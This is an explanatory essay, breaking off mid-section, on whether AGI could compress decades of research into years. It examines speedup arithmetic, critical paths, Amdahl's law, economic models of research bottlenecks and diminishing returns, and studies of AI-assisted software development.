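# How long new technologies would take to develop after AGI: the limits of parallel research and the effect of smarter researchers

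## The claim that AI will compress decades of research into a few years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work of human experts about as well as they do, though some writers set a slightly higher standard. Most people who expect AGI also expect it to speed up research, because it could do the work of scientists and engineers. Technologies that now look generations away, such as self-copying space probes or drugs that greatly extend healthy life, would then come much sooner.

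Forecasters often estimate how soon a technology will arrive after AGI by dividing the time human researchers would need by how many times faster AI makes research. If a technology is a century away at the pace of human research and AI makes research a hundred times faster, the technology arrives one year after AGI. The factor of a hundred is a speedup factor, meaning the development time at the human pace divided by the development time with AI. Development time is the calendar time from a stated starting point (here, the arrival of AGI) to the first working version of the technology.

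Mass production comes after that and has a separate timeline. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, distinguishes a "technology explosion", a large and sustained rise in the rate of technological progress, from the "industrial explosion" that may follow, when robots and factories build more robots and factories. Working solar panels already existed in 1976, and since then their price per watt has fallen more than 200-fold while installed capacity has grown more than 100,000-fold. "Nanotechnology within two years" could mean one device on a laboratory bench or an entire industry, which is a much bigger claim.

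Versions of the compression claim differ in how large a speedup they predict and in which fields. Situational Awareness' *II. From AGI to Superintelligence* claims that hundreds of millions of AGIs could compress a decade of progress in AI algorithms into a year or less. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted a tenfold acceleration in biology and medicine, or a century of progress in a decade, according to Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency*.

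### What the hundred multiplies

"A hundred times" can refer to the number of researchers, how fast each of them thinks, or the pace of progress. The research time should be divided only by the increase in the pace of progress, because having a hundred times as many researchers, or researchers who think a hundred times faster, does not guarantee that progress will be a hundred times faster.

Copies are the AI researchers working at the same time. Software is easy to duplicate, so a hundredfold increase in copies is probably the easiest of these changes to picture. But a second team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing. Phil Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, makes the same point about ideas in general, that two copies of a blueprint are worth no more than one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological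 singularity* (2026), he argues that extra researchers speed up progress only as far as the work divides into different useful tasks that they can do simultaneously and then fit back together. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who are optimists in this debate, reckon that a hundred times the research effort in a given year makes progress about thirty times faster. On that figure alone, the technology a century away would take a little over three years, but the figure is a rough assumption about the whole economy and may fit any one technology badly.

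Thinking speed is how many times faster than a human a single AI researcher works through the same chain of thought. In a hypothetical ten-year project, scientists spend two years thinking and eight years waiting for cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment. Researchers who think a hundred times faster would finish the thinking in about a week, but the project would still take just over eight years, a speedup of roughly 1.25 times. The proportions vary by field, and a project in pure mathematics might be nearly all thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones ties the effect of AI on any field to the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Even if productivity is very high, the effect still depends on the other two factors.

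If progress were a hundred times faster, a technology that would otherwise take a century would by definition arrive in a year. A forecaster who starts from that speedup has therefore assumed what the calculation was supposed to find out.

AI researchers might also be better at research, which is a separate change from having more copies, thinking faster or multiplying the pace of research. Insight here means the quality of research, such as choosing better questions, experiments and designs, so that fewer attempts are enough or a different route opens up. Superintelligence is AI that reasons far better than the best human experts, not just faster or in greater numbers. Trammell lists growing intelligence, including better "research taste", as a channel separate from growth in the number of simulated researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that in some fields exceptional people are hundreds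 of times more productive than their peers, though human brains differ only modestly in size.

Dividing the time humans would need by AI's speedup gives too short an estimate if it ignores waiting and duplicated work, but it can give too long an estimate if it ignores insight. A human timetable of a hundred years assumes the experiments that humans would run. If a better researcher could get the same result with a tenth of those experiments, a hundred years would be too high a number to start from.

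AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins instead of measuring them in the laboratory, is a partial example of this compression from before AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed 80 years to produce what AlphaFold produced in one. They add that the predictions do not replace everything the experiments provided, such as finer detail that matters for designing drugs. The 80-fold speedup therefore applies to only one output of structural biology and is a poor guide to how much sooner a new medicine would arrive.

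### How MacAskill and Moorhouse get a century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse make the most developed public argument for a general compression of research. Their argument starts from growth rates, and its "times faster" figures are easy to misread.

The paper begins with how quickly the supply of AI labour grows. On its figures from early 2025, the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability falls about tenfold a year. As evidence, it cites GPT-3.5, which cost $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) in late 2022; less than three years later, a better model cost about four cents. The stock of computing hardware available for running models also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends increase the number of instances that can run at the same level of ability about 25-fold a year. Forethought, the institute behind the paper, gives the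 rate in its short summary as more than twentyfold.

For this estimate, MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that every improvement goes into running more AI researchers of the same quality. They think this understates the growth, because developers could gain more by running fewer, smarter ones.

Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year. A 25-fold annual rise in AI effort is an increase of 2,400%, which is 600 times as large, so they state that AI effort grows "600x faster". In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold, or 400%, a year, so the ratio is 100. This ratio compares growth rates and doesn't measure how many AI researchers there are or how fast they work, so dividing a human timetable by 100 would be a mistake.

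The fast growth in AI research effort starts from a tiny base, so it changes little until AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers do. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this parity is likely within two decades and could come much sooner. The decade in "a century in a decade" starts at parity, though they allow that fixed lags of a few years could delay it.

Next they ask how much progress the extra effort buys, using a standard equation from the economics of growth:

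g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the growth rate of technology, S is research effort, A is the level of technology reached and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they set at 0.75, reduces the effect of added effort because researchers get in one another's way. The exponent β, set at 2.4, makes each advance harder than the last. β has to be large to fit the historical record. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020 while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

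With those values, fitting a century of ordinary progress into ten years would require research effort to rise roughly 620-fold by the end of the decade. Effort would first have to jump about 21.5-fold to make progress ten times faster immediately, because 21.5 raised to the power 0.75 is ten. To hold that pace while ideas get harder to find, effort would then have to grow 40% a year, ten times its usual rate, which would multiply it by about another 29 over the decade. If effort grew smoothly instead, with no initial jump, it would have to about double every year.

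The conservative scenario easily exceeds this threshold. It assumes that developers cannot make training runs any larger, AI does not accelerate its own improvement, efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, and hardware for running models doubles annually. Research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over the decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that this would yield more than three hundred years' worth of progress.

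In that result, research effort is ten million times greater at the end of the decade, but progress is on average only a little over thirty times faster. Even in an argument for explosive change, then, the increase in effort is several hundred thousand times larger than the increase in pace.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that developing a technology takes more than thinking, and that the need for experiments and equipment will slow AI researchers. To allow for this, they raise the required increase in effort to 10,000-fold. They compare this with a low-end projection of ten billion-fold growth, but their own conservative scenario gives ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times the required increase. They conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

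The margin is much thinner if extra researchers add less than the equation implies. MacAskill and Moorhouse, crediting Trammell, replace the power of 0.75 with a logarithm in a footnote, so that each multiplication of effort by a given factor adds only a fixed amount to the pace. Ten million times the effort then makes progress about thirteen times faster, if the growing difficulty of finding ideas is ignored. They concede that with this difficulty included, the case "no longer seems clear". This seems the most important concession in the calculation, because the equation is based on a period when research effort grew by a few per cent a year, and the argument applies it to a ten-million-fold increase.

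### Do human researchers get credit for better tools?

One published objection is that the growth rates for AI and human research effort do not measure the same thing. The AI rate includes every improvement in chips and software, but the 4% rate for humans leaves out the additional computing power and better instruments that human researchers also get each year.

The objection is fair to the headline ratio. If better tools doubled each human researcher's productivity every year, a very generous assumption, human effort would grow by a little over 100% a year and the ratio would fall from 600 to about 22. But the argument barely depends on the ratio. It requires only that total effort at least double each year after parity, and 25-fold or fivefold growth is enough for that however fast human effort is growing.

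The objection also affects β, which is estimated by comparing past progress with past research effort. If human effort, including the contribution of tools, grew faster than 4%, then past progress took more effort than the equation assumes, and ideas must be getting harder to find more quickly. Recalculating with 8% growth in human effort, and with β raised to fit the same history, roughly halves the three hundred years in the conservative scenario. With 12% growth, about one century is left. The objection therefore weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it, unless tools have improved human research much faster than most people would guess.

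In a reply, one author defends the use of long-running trends and agrees that good benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to real work, but does not answer the point about tools.

The same critic argues that the factors behind the growth rate depend on one another, because investors will stop paying for chips if algorithms stop improving. This is a reasonable worry about the 25-fold figure, but it matters less for the conservative scenario, where efficiency gains of 2.5-fold a year would multiply effort nearly 10,000-fold in ten years even with no new hardware. Effort would fall short only if both kinds of progress slowed severely.

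### From an average to a particular technology

Even if the calculation is right, it gives an average over all of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on this in one of their answers to the problem of slow experiments. They argue that a century's worth of progress could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology even if medicine and particle physics stood still. This is a good defence of the average, but it also means we can't conclude that a particular medicine judged to be a century away will arrive within ten years.

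Progress is also uneven within the decade, which the average does not show. MacAskill and Moorhouse do not give yearly figures, but they can be calculated from the equation. If effort grows fivefold a year from parity, the first year brings about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and the first two years together bring seven or eight. Most of the three centuries' worth comes in the second half of the decade. If effort grows 25-fold a year, as in their aggressive scenario, the first two years bring about thirty years' worth.

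Some forecasters expect far more than that in the same time. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts the course of AI, argues that a vast population of superhuman AI agents would invent technologies radically faster than humans could. After a year or two, she says, they would likely develop "truly sci-fi technologies like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology". Molecular nanotechnology means machinery that builds things with molecular precision. If humans would need a century to develop it, the agents would have to do so fifty to a hundred times faster, starting almost at once. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, adding more human-level copies does not produce that speedup, even at their aggressive growth rate. But Cotra's agents are superhuman, and the equation has no term for researchers who find a shorter route. Much of the difference between the two forecasts must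 therefore come from insight, thinking speed, or a belief that nanotechnology would take humans less than a century.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes Cotra's claim and splits it in two. The first part is that AI systems will improve very rapidly once they automate AI research, which the paper treats as quite plausible. The second is that enough extremely capable AI workers could build such technologies within a couple of years. The paper leaves the second part open because it depends on how hard each technology is to develop, and almost nobody has tried to estimate that one technology at a time. If Cotra is right, governments would have perhaps two years between the automation of AI research and machinery that could remake manufacturing and weapons. They would have longer, however many AI researchers there were, if the work includes even a few long experiments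 that nobody can shorten or avoid.

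## Research steps that must wait for earlier steps or for the physical world

A few long experiments can delay a whole technology because some steps in a project have to follow one another. The longest chain of such steps, called the critical path, sets the project's minimum duration.

Suppose a team wants to take a new drug to the end of its first large trial in patients. Designing the compound takes two months. Growing the cells to test it on takes four months and can start at the same time as the design work. The cell test needs both the compound and the cells, and lasts three months. A twelve-month animal study follows. Once the design is finished, other staff can start building the production equipment, which takes ten months. The patient trial lasts eighteen months and can't begin until the animal study is over and the equipment works.

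These steps add up to 49 months, but the project takes 37 because some of them overlap. The critical path consists of growing the cells (4 months), the cell test (3), the animal study (12) and the patient trial (18). Extra staff cannot finish the project sooner unless they shorten one of those four steps. If AI designed the compound in an afternoon, the project would still take 37 months, because the cell test could not start until the cells were ready.

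Shortening a step on the critical path does shorten the project, but often by less than the time saved on that step. If the team could do the animal study in two months instead of twelve, the project would finish only seven months sooner, because the patient trial would then have to wait for the equipment. The critical path would now run through the design, the equipment and the trial (2 + 10 + 18 months).

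### Why a step has to wait

Researchers often cannot design an experiment until they have seen the results of the previous one. If a project needs ten successive rounds of planning and experiment, each with a week of thinking and three weeks in the laboratory, it takes forty weeks. Researchers who could think instantly would still need thirty weeks.

Extra laboratories can sometimes save time by running tests simultaneously instead of one after another. Suppose a team is looking for the highest safe dose among a thousand candidates. It can test the middle dose, then the middle of whichever half remains, and so on, which takes about ten tests in a row. With enough equipment, it could instead test all thousand doses at once, at about a hundred times the cost. This works because the team can list every test in advance. It can't plan a test in advance if the question only occurs to someone after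 seeing the result of an earlier experiment.

Other steps must wait for a physical process to finish. A training run for an AI model takes weeks or months on a given set of chips, and builders have to let concrete harden before they put weight on it. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman describes many such waits in biomedical research. Cell lines have to grow, and breeding mice with the right genes takes many months. For some diseases, researchers get no meaningful result until the animals have aged. Recruiting people for a clinical study takes years.

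Blekhman's list also includes waits that institutions create. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and approvals for work with patients, animals or protected data can take many months more. The list is commentary and has no figures for how much of a typical project each wait takes up. Separating the institutional waits from the biological ones is still useful, because a university could speed up ethics approval but not the ageing of a mouse.

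The start-up Capable shows how much of the delay can come from queues. It says its laboratory can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of the six parts of its platform is the AI that designs drugs. The company also built its own animal facility, obtained approval for its protocols in advance and kept veterinarians on standby. These measures remove the waiting between steps, but a study that needs old mice would take as long there as anywhere else.

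The COVID-19 vaccines are probably the best-known case of fast design followed by slow testing. Scientists in China published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on the design of their vaccine two days later. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, a trial with about 30,000 people began on 27 July, and the US regulator authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Design took two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and authorisation, so an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have shortened the process by less than 1%. The quick design depended on years of earlier research on related coronaviruses.

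The trial's rules made some of the testing time unavoidable. Volunteers took two doses four weeks apart, and the regulator wanted a median of two months' follow-up after the second dose. Those requirements add up to about three months, however many scientists were available. Money could shorten other parts. A larger trial reaches its target number of infections sooner, and the companies saved time by starting to manufacture before they knew whether their vaccines worked.

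### Ideas that depend on earlier ideas

Theoretical research can also have steps that must wait for earlier ones. Einstein's general relativity uses a geometry of curved spaces that Bernhard Riemann set out in the 1850s. Without Riemann's work, physicists would have had to invent that geometry before they could formulate the theory.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that some theoretical research needs many years of work in sequence. His example is AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. He supposes that solving it takes 1,000 person-years, of which 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people work on at the same time. The other 100 form four pieces of 25 years each, and adding people does not shorten any of them. A thousand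 researchers would therefore need 25 years, rather than the one year it would take if all the work could be divided evenly among them.

Soares gives two reasons why such work is hard to divide. A researcher may have to withdraw for several years to rework the basic concepts. A field can also develop around slightly wrong concepts, until a new generation learns enough of them to see what is wrong. His examples are general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* uses the same examples to discuss how researchers might divide such work.

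These examples show that some theoretical work is serial, but not how much, because Soares picked two famous cases of one person rethinking a subject. By contrast, a thousand laboratories can measure the shapes of a thousand proteins at once, because most proteins can be measured without first knowing the shapes of the others. Extra researchers speed up this work, at least until they run out of proteins or equipment. They also need to divide the work and combine the results, a limit that Trammell's work for Epoch AI treats separately. Soares makes a similar distinction within alignment, where he thinks many people could study the behaviour of existing AI systems in parallel.

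His argument also applies less to AI researchers than it first appears to. The 25 years in the illustration are years of human thought, and AI that thinks a hundred times faster could get through them in three months if the ideas needed no experiments. Waiting for a new generation of researchers may also be a problem only for humans, since a developer could perhaps train a new AI without the old framework in much less time than a person needs to grow up and get a doctorate. Theory that must be developed in sequence is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that relies on more copies, but a much smaller one to a plan that relies on faster thinking. Neither approach would shorten an experiment that has to wait for mice to age.

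### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much a whole project speeds up when only part of it gets faster. It is named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who was interested in how much a computer gains from adding processors.

Let the project take one unit of time at the old pace. A share p of that time goes on steps that AI makes s times faster, so those steps now take p/s. The remaining steps still take 1 − p. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s, and dividing the old time by the new one gives

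speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If only a fraction p of the work speeds up, the whole project can go at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast, however fast that fraction gets. The limit is 100 times as fast if 1% of the work gets no faster, and 10 times if 10% gets no faster.

| Share of the time that AI accelerates | Those steps go 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
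| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 1,000 |

The table also shows that speeding up 99% of a project's time a hundredfold makes the whole project only 50 times faster. At the other extreme, Blekhman supposes that reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of a research project. Making them a hundred times faster would then save just under 5% of the project's time.

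In the formula, p has to be a share of the time on the critical path, because a share of tasks, staff or cost can give the wrong answer. In the drug project described earlier, designing the compound accounts for two of the 49 months of work but is not on the critical path, so speeding it up would not finish the project any sooner.

Amdahl's law also assumes that the steps of a project stay the same. Researchers can shrink the slow part of a project by learning as much from five experiments as others learn from fifty, or by finding a route that avoids the slow steps. Acceleration also creates new steps, such as checking a much larger amount of AI-written work. The formula doesn't account for these changes, so a tenfold limit on speedup applies only to that particular way of doing the project.

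### The dispute over a 2,000-fold speedup

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, used the law to argue against AI 2027, one of the best-known forecasts of fast progress. In this scenario, published in 2025, AI systems automate AI research and go on to surpass humans at all cognitive work. AI 2027 estimates the timetable by estimating how long each stage would take human researchers working only on software, then dividing by a speedup factor.

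In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman gives AI 2027's median estimates. Humans would need 19 years to get from an AI that can do the job of the best human AI researcher to one that is vastly better, and another 95 years to reach superintelligence in every field. The assumed speedup is 5 times once AI can do everything the best coders do, 25 times when it matches the best researcher, 250 times when it is vastly better, and 2,000 times at full superintelligence. At these speeds, more than a century of human work would fit into a few years.

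By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 2,000 requires that no more than 0.05% of the work stay at the old pace, which is a little over four hours in a project that takes a year. Newman doubts that so little of AI development would stay at the old pace. Besides running experiments, people collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and test for safety, and some of their judgments have no clear right answer. He says the law often starts to matter when engineers try to make a system just twice as fast.

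AI 2027 had tried to answer this by imagining an AI that cannot help carry out experiments, which takes up half of researchers' time, but is excellent at choosing them. If the AI chooses much better experiments, progress could more than double even though half the work goes no faster. The law's assumption would fail here because the better choices change which steps the project contains. Newman replies that AI research has far more than two ingredients and that one of them cannot always make up for another.

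Newman later withdrew the objection in its original form. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he explains that he had misunderstood the milestones, taking "superhuman AI researcher" to mean a system that excels at what people with that job title do. On the intended definition, the system matches or beats people at nearly everything that goes into improving AI, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, so no human task is left to hold it back. The remaining question is how long such a system would take to build, and Newman now thinks it could take longer than he had assumed.

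The definition covers work that people do, but an experiment on a fixed number of chips takes time even if a perfect researcher designed it. Newman still finds the largest speedups hard to accept when the supplies of computing power, real-world data and human experts stay roughly constant.

If thinking takes up half of a project's time, slowing it a hundredfold makes the project about fifty times longer, but speeding it up a hundredfold doesn't quite halve the project's length. So, at least for thinking speed, one commenter's defense of the large speedups doesn't hold. The commenter argues that an AI company with the same chips as OpenAI but only 300 researchers, all mediocre and a hundred times slower, would surely make much slower progress, so faster, better and more numerous researchers should make much faster progress.

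The comparison is more convincing for the quality of research. One commenter estimates that better judgement and flawless execution could make the same computing power more than a hundred times as useful, partly because the best employees at AI companies seem to use it about ten times as well as the median employee. But the tenfold gap is a guess, and the estimate extrapolates from it well beyond the human range.

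### Jones's model of bottlenecks

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed division between fast and slow work. But in Jones's model, a research group can respond to AI by moving its money to the tasks that remain slow.

In Jones's model, the number θ measures the strength of the bottlenecks. If θ were 1, progress would follow the ordinary average of how well researchers do each task, so brilliance at one could make up for failure at another. At θ = −1, it follows the harmonic mean, which stays much closer to the smallest values. In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones points out that the harmonic mean of one and infinity is two. If half the tasks in cancer research became instant and free, and nothing else changed, progress would only double. Amdahl's law, which Jones notes corresponds to θ = −1, gives the same answer.

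In 2019, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. It appeared to be below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. Those estimates come from differences among people who do research together, so they are only indirect evidence of how well AI can make up for a shortage of something else. As a rougher check, Jones points out that a computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by nearly as much.

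The model gives the factor by which AI initially raises the pace of progress for a fixed research budget:

factor = [ρ(1 − k) + m^(−b) · k · (1 − ρ(1 − γ))/γ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here ρ is the fraction of their present tasks that humans keep, k is the share of research spending that goes to machines and other non-labour inputs today, γ is the share of tasks that machines do today, and m is how many times more productive machines become. As m grows without limit, the second term in the brackets vanishes. With θ = −1, b is one half and the factor becomes 1/(ρ(1 − k))².

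Jones sets k at one third, based on American and OECD figures. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do but took over no others, research would go 2.25 times faster. If AI also took over a quarter of human tasks, the maximum speedup would be 4 times, and if it took over 90% of them, 225 times. However intelligent AI is, it can't make research ten times faster until it takes over about half of human research tasks. If it takes over 60% of them, a tenfold speedup requires machines to become about a hundred times more productive, and at 80% they need to become only ten times more productive. In this model, the range of research tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

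The figure of 225 is much larger than Amdahl's law would allow. The human tasks that remain in that case originally took one fifteenth of the budget, so making everything else instant and free raises the pace fifteenfold, as in Amdahl's law. The group can then spend its entire budget on the remaining tasks, fifteen times as much as before, and the model assumes that this makes them go fifteen times faster, for a total speedup of 15 × 15 = 225.

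That second step is reasonable if the remaining work is a large batch of laboratory tests, because the group can hire more technicians, but not if it is a two-year follow-up of patients. Jones measures progress per dollar, and money saved elsewhere does not shorten the follow-up. For a project held up by a fixed wait, the limit would be nearer 15 than 225, and even that assumes the wait takes up the same share of the time as of the spending.

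Jones thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the tasks are cognitive. He expects a modest acceleration in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share of the work. He says that AlphaFold's protein shapes help drug designers but will not make the discovery of cancer drugs ten times faster, because so many experimental steps come afterwards. This fits the vaccine timetable, though Jones has not estimated the model's values for any of the fields he mentions.

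### What happened when AI sped up coding

Software is a useful test because AI has already made a large difference to one stage of the work. Developers save code changes as "commits", then submit a group of them as a "pull request", which colleagues review before adding it to the main program. Eventually the developers package the program as a release for others to use.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, then compared what the two did next. Using the whole range of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, led developers to write about seventeen times as many lines of code and make 180% more commits (saved sets of changes).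 But they worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing the code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this human work, so more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. On Jones's scale this would be θ = −3, a stronger bottleneck than in his median field, although the two models arrange the tasks differently. The result counts against the expectation that software would be among the easiest fields to accelerate.

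The gains were even smaller among users. From mid-2025, the number of new apps rose in three of four app marketplaces and hardly changed in the fourth, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Some of the extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to find the good ones, and the data don't show which. The study also has little direct information on quality and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Counting releases would also miss any increase in the number of improvements per release.

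A second study shows a company getting past the slow step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output of pull requests within a year. The firm put no limit on their use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study estimated the effect of AI by comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose use had stayed the same.

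Developers' output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept growing as they gained experience. The firm approached its target only in the tenth month. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. But the share of changes that developers later had to undo and the number of later fixes both stayed flat.

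Human review would have limited the firm's output if the firm had kept its old list of steps. Instead, the firm changed the list by letting software do more of the reviewing, and the usual signs of trouble had not appeared by April 2026. Much of the human review may have been unnecessary, or its benefits, such as colleagues understanding each other's code, may take longer to disappear. He and colleagues measured pull requests rather than finished products, so the doubling they found is compatible with the much smaller rise in releases on GitHub.

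The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up with the many AI-assisted code changes. The interviews suggest that teams may turn to AI review because they already have more changes than they can read.

The slow step in all three studies was a person reading and judging code, which AGI should be able to do about as well. The results are therefore good evidence about partial automation but weaker evidence about research after AGI. People might still choose to check the work themselves, and research would then have to wait for them. A drug trial, by contrast, would need its follow-up period even if everyone trusted the AI completely.

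## What more copies and faster copies each add

Some steps on a project's critical path consist mostly of thinking. A developer could shorten them by putting more copies of an AI researcher on the work or by making each copy think faster. Economists have mainly studied the effect of adding researchers, because employers can hire more scientists but not scientists who think fifty times faster.

The stepping-on-toes exponent, λ in MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation, measures the effect of adding researchers. It comes from a growth model in Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995). (Benjamin Jones, who built the model of bottlenecks, is a different economist.) Charles Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts earlier models, which implied that growth speeds up as research effort grows. In his model, the pace of progress at any given level of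 technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power λ. Doubling the pace takes twice the effort if λ is 1 and four times the effort if λ is 0.5.

| Value of λ | Pace with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the pace | Researchers needed for 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 times | 100,000 times as many | 10 billion times |
| 0.4 | 6.3 times | 316 times | 100,000 times |
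| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times | 100 times |

Dividing a human timetable by the number of copies therefore means assuming that λ is 1. With a hundred times as many researchers, a technology that is 100 years away would take 1 year if λ is 1, 4 years if it is 0.7, 16 years if it is 0.4 and 40 years if it is 0.2.

### Which causes apply to AI copies

Human researchers get in one another's way for several reasons, and some of them would matter much less for copies of an AI.

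Duplicated work is the best-known reason. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed for the telephone on 14 February 1876, a few hours apart. A simulation in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) gives some idea of how much effort chance duplication can waste. Researchers throw darts at random at a board with a hundred cells, each representing a possible invention. With a hundred throws, about 36 on average hit a cell that an earlier dart had hit.

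Copies inside one company could avoid much of this duplication by working from a shared list, at least where someone can list the options in advance. Rival companies that keep their research secret would still duplicate one another's work. Copies of the same model may also be more alike than human colleagues, and so more likely to have the same idea. One sceptic suggests that a thousand AI research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over.

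Coordinating many AI copies could be easier or harder than coordinating as many people. People spend much of their time explaining things to each other, whereas AI copies might share what they learn almost instantly. But someone still has to decide which copy does what and fit the results together, and that work may grow faster than the number of copies.

A field tends to hire its strongest candidates first, so the ten-thousandth researcher is probably weaker than the hundredth. Rapid hiring also pushes up salaries, so doubling spending less than doubles the number of researchers. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) points out that both effects distort measures of research effort, making extra effort look less useful than it would if every recruit were as good as the last and cost the same. The ten-thousandth copy of an AI is as good as the first, so on this count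 λ should be higher for copies than for people.

Shortages of equipment, however, could make λ lower for AIs than it has been for people, whose equipment has usually grown along with their numbers. A developer could copy an AI a million times long before anyone could build a million more laboratories. In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) used American data for 1968 to 2019, with patent applications as the output, to estimate that the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research equipment is 0.7 to 0.8. A value below 1 means that the two are complements, so extra researchers without extra equipment soon add little.

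### Estimates of the exponent

Published estimates are mostly low. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined the results of earlier studies and found an average of about 0.2, along with some evidence of publication bias. Estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour and lower in studies that cover only rich countries.

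Forecasters of AI progress generally use higher values, from about 0.4 to MacAskill and Moorhouse's 0.75. Erdil and colleagues fitted the same equation to American data and got 1.33, which, taken literally, would mean that researchers help one another more than they get in the way. But the standard error was above 0.8, so the data are compatible with almost any proposed value, including zero.

The data are this uninformative because the equation's other exponent, β, is also unknown. It measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Crowding and harder ideas both appear in the data as more researchers each making less progress, a pattern that Bloom, Jones and colleagues find in many fields.

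American figures illustrate the problem. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity, the usual proxy for the level of technology, grew by an average of 1.41% a year, while research effort grew by 5.15%. If both grow steadily, the equation holds whenever λ × 5.15 equals β × 1.41. Infinitely many pairs of values satisfy this condition, including a λ of 1 with a β of about 3.7 and a λ of 0.4 with a β of about 1.5.

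The exponents λ and β can be estimated separately only from departures from steady growth, and there have been few. The two American series have a correlation of 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of data are therefore equivalent to about three independent observations, which makes it "hopeless" to estimate λ and β individually. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the returns to research, is much easier to estimate. The estimate is about 0.25, provided that λ is above zero.

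This uncertainty matters more for the first year after AGI than for the first decade. Suppose research effort suddenly rises a hundredfold and stays there. With a λ of 1 and a β of 3.7, the equation gives about 35 years' worth of ordinary progress in the first year. With a λ of 0.4 and a β of 1.5, it gives 6. Over ten years the totals are 77 and 40, because ideas become harder to find sooner in the case with the faster start. Two forecasters who agree about the past could therefore disagree sixfold about the first year and twofold about the decade.

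Deciding what to count as research effort is also a problem. For progress in chess programs, one could count only the people working on the leading programs or everyone in the world working on game-playing software. The narrower group can grow much faster because it starts smaller. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light among their cases but gave up, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they couldn't work out whose research to count.

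Researchers disagree over whether ideas are getting harder to find. *Are ideas being fished out?* (Klüppel and Knott, 2022) found that, within individual American firms, new knowledge becomes easier to produce as existing knowledge accumulates. This may not hold for whole fields, but if it did, crowding might explain more of the fall in output per researcher, and λ would be lower than most forecasters assume.

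None of this justifies a forecast based on a single value. Calculating with both 0.4 and 0.7 seems reasonable, but the range between them is not a confidence interval.

### Several attempts at one uncertain step

Extra researchers can also help by trying different solutions to the same problem at once. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his light bulb filament, and DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that produced nylon.

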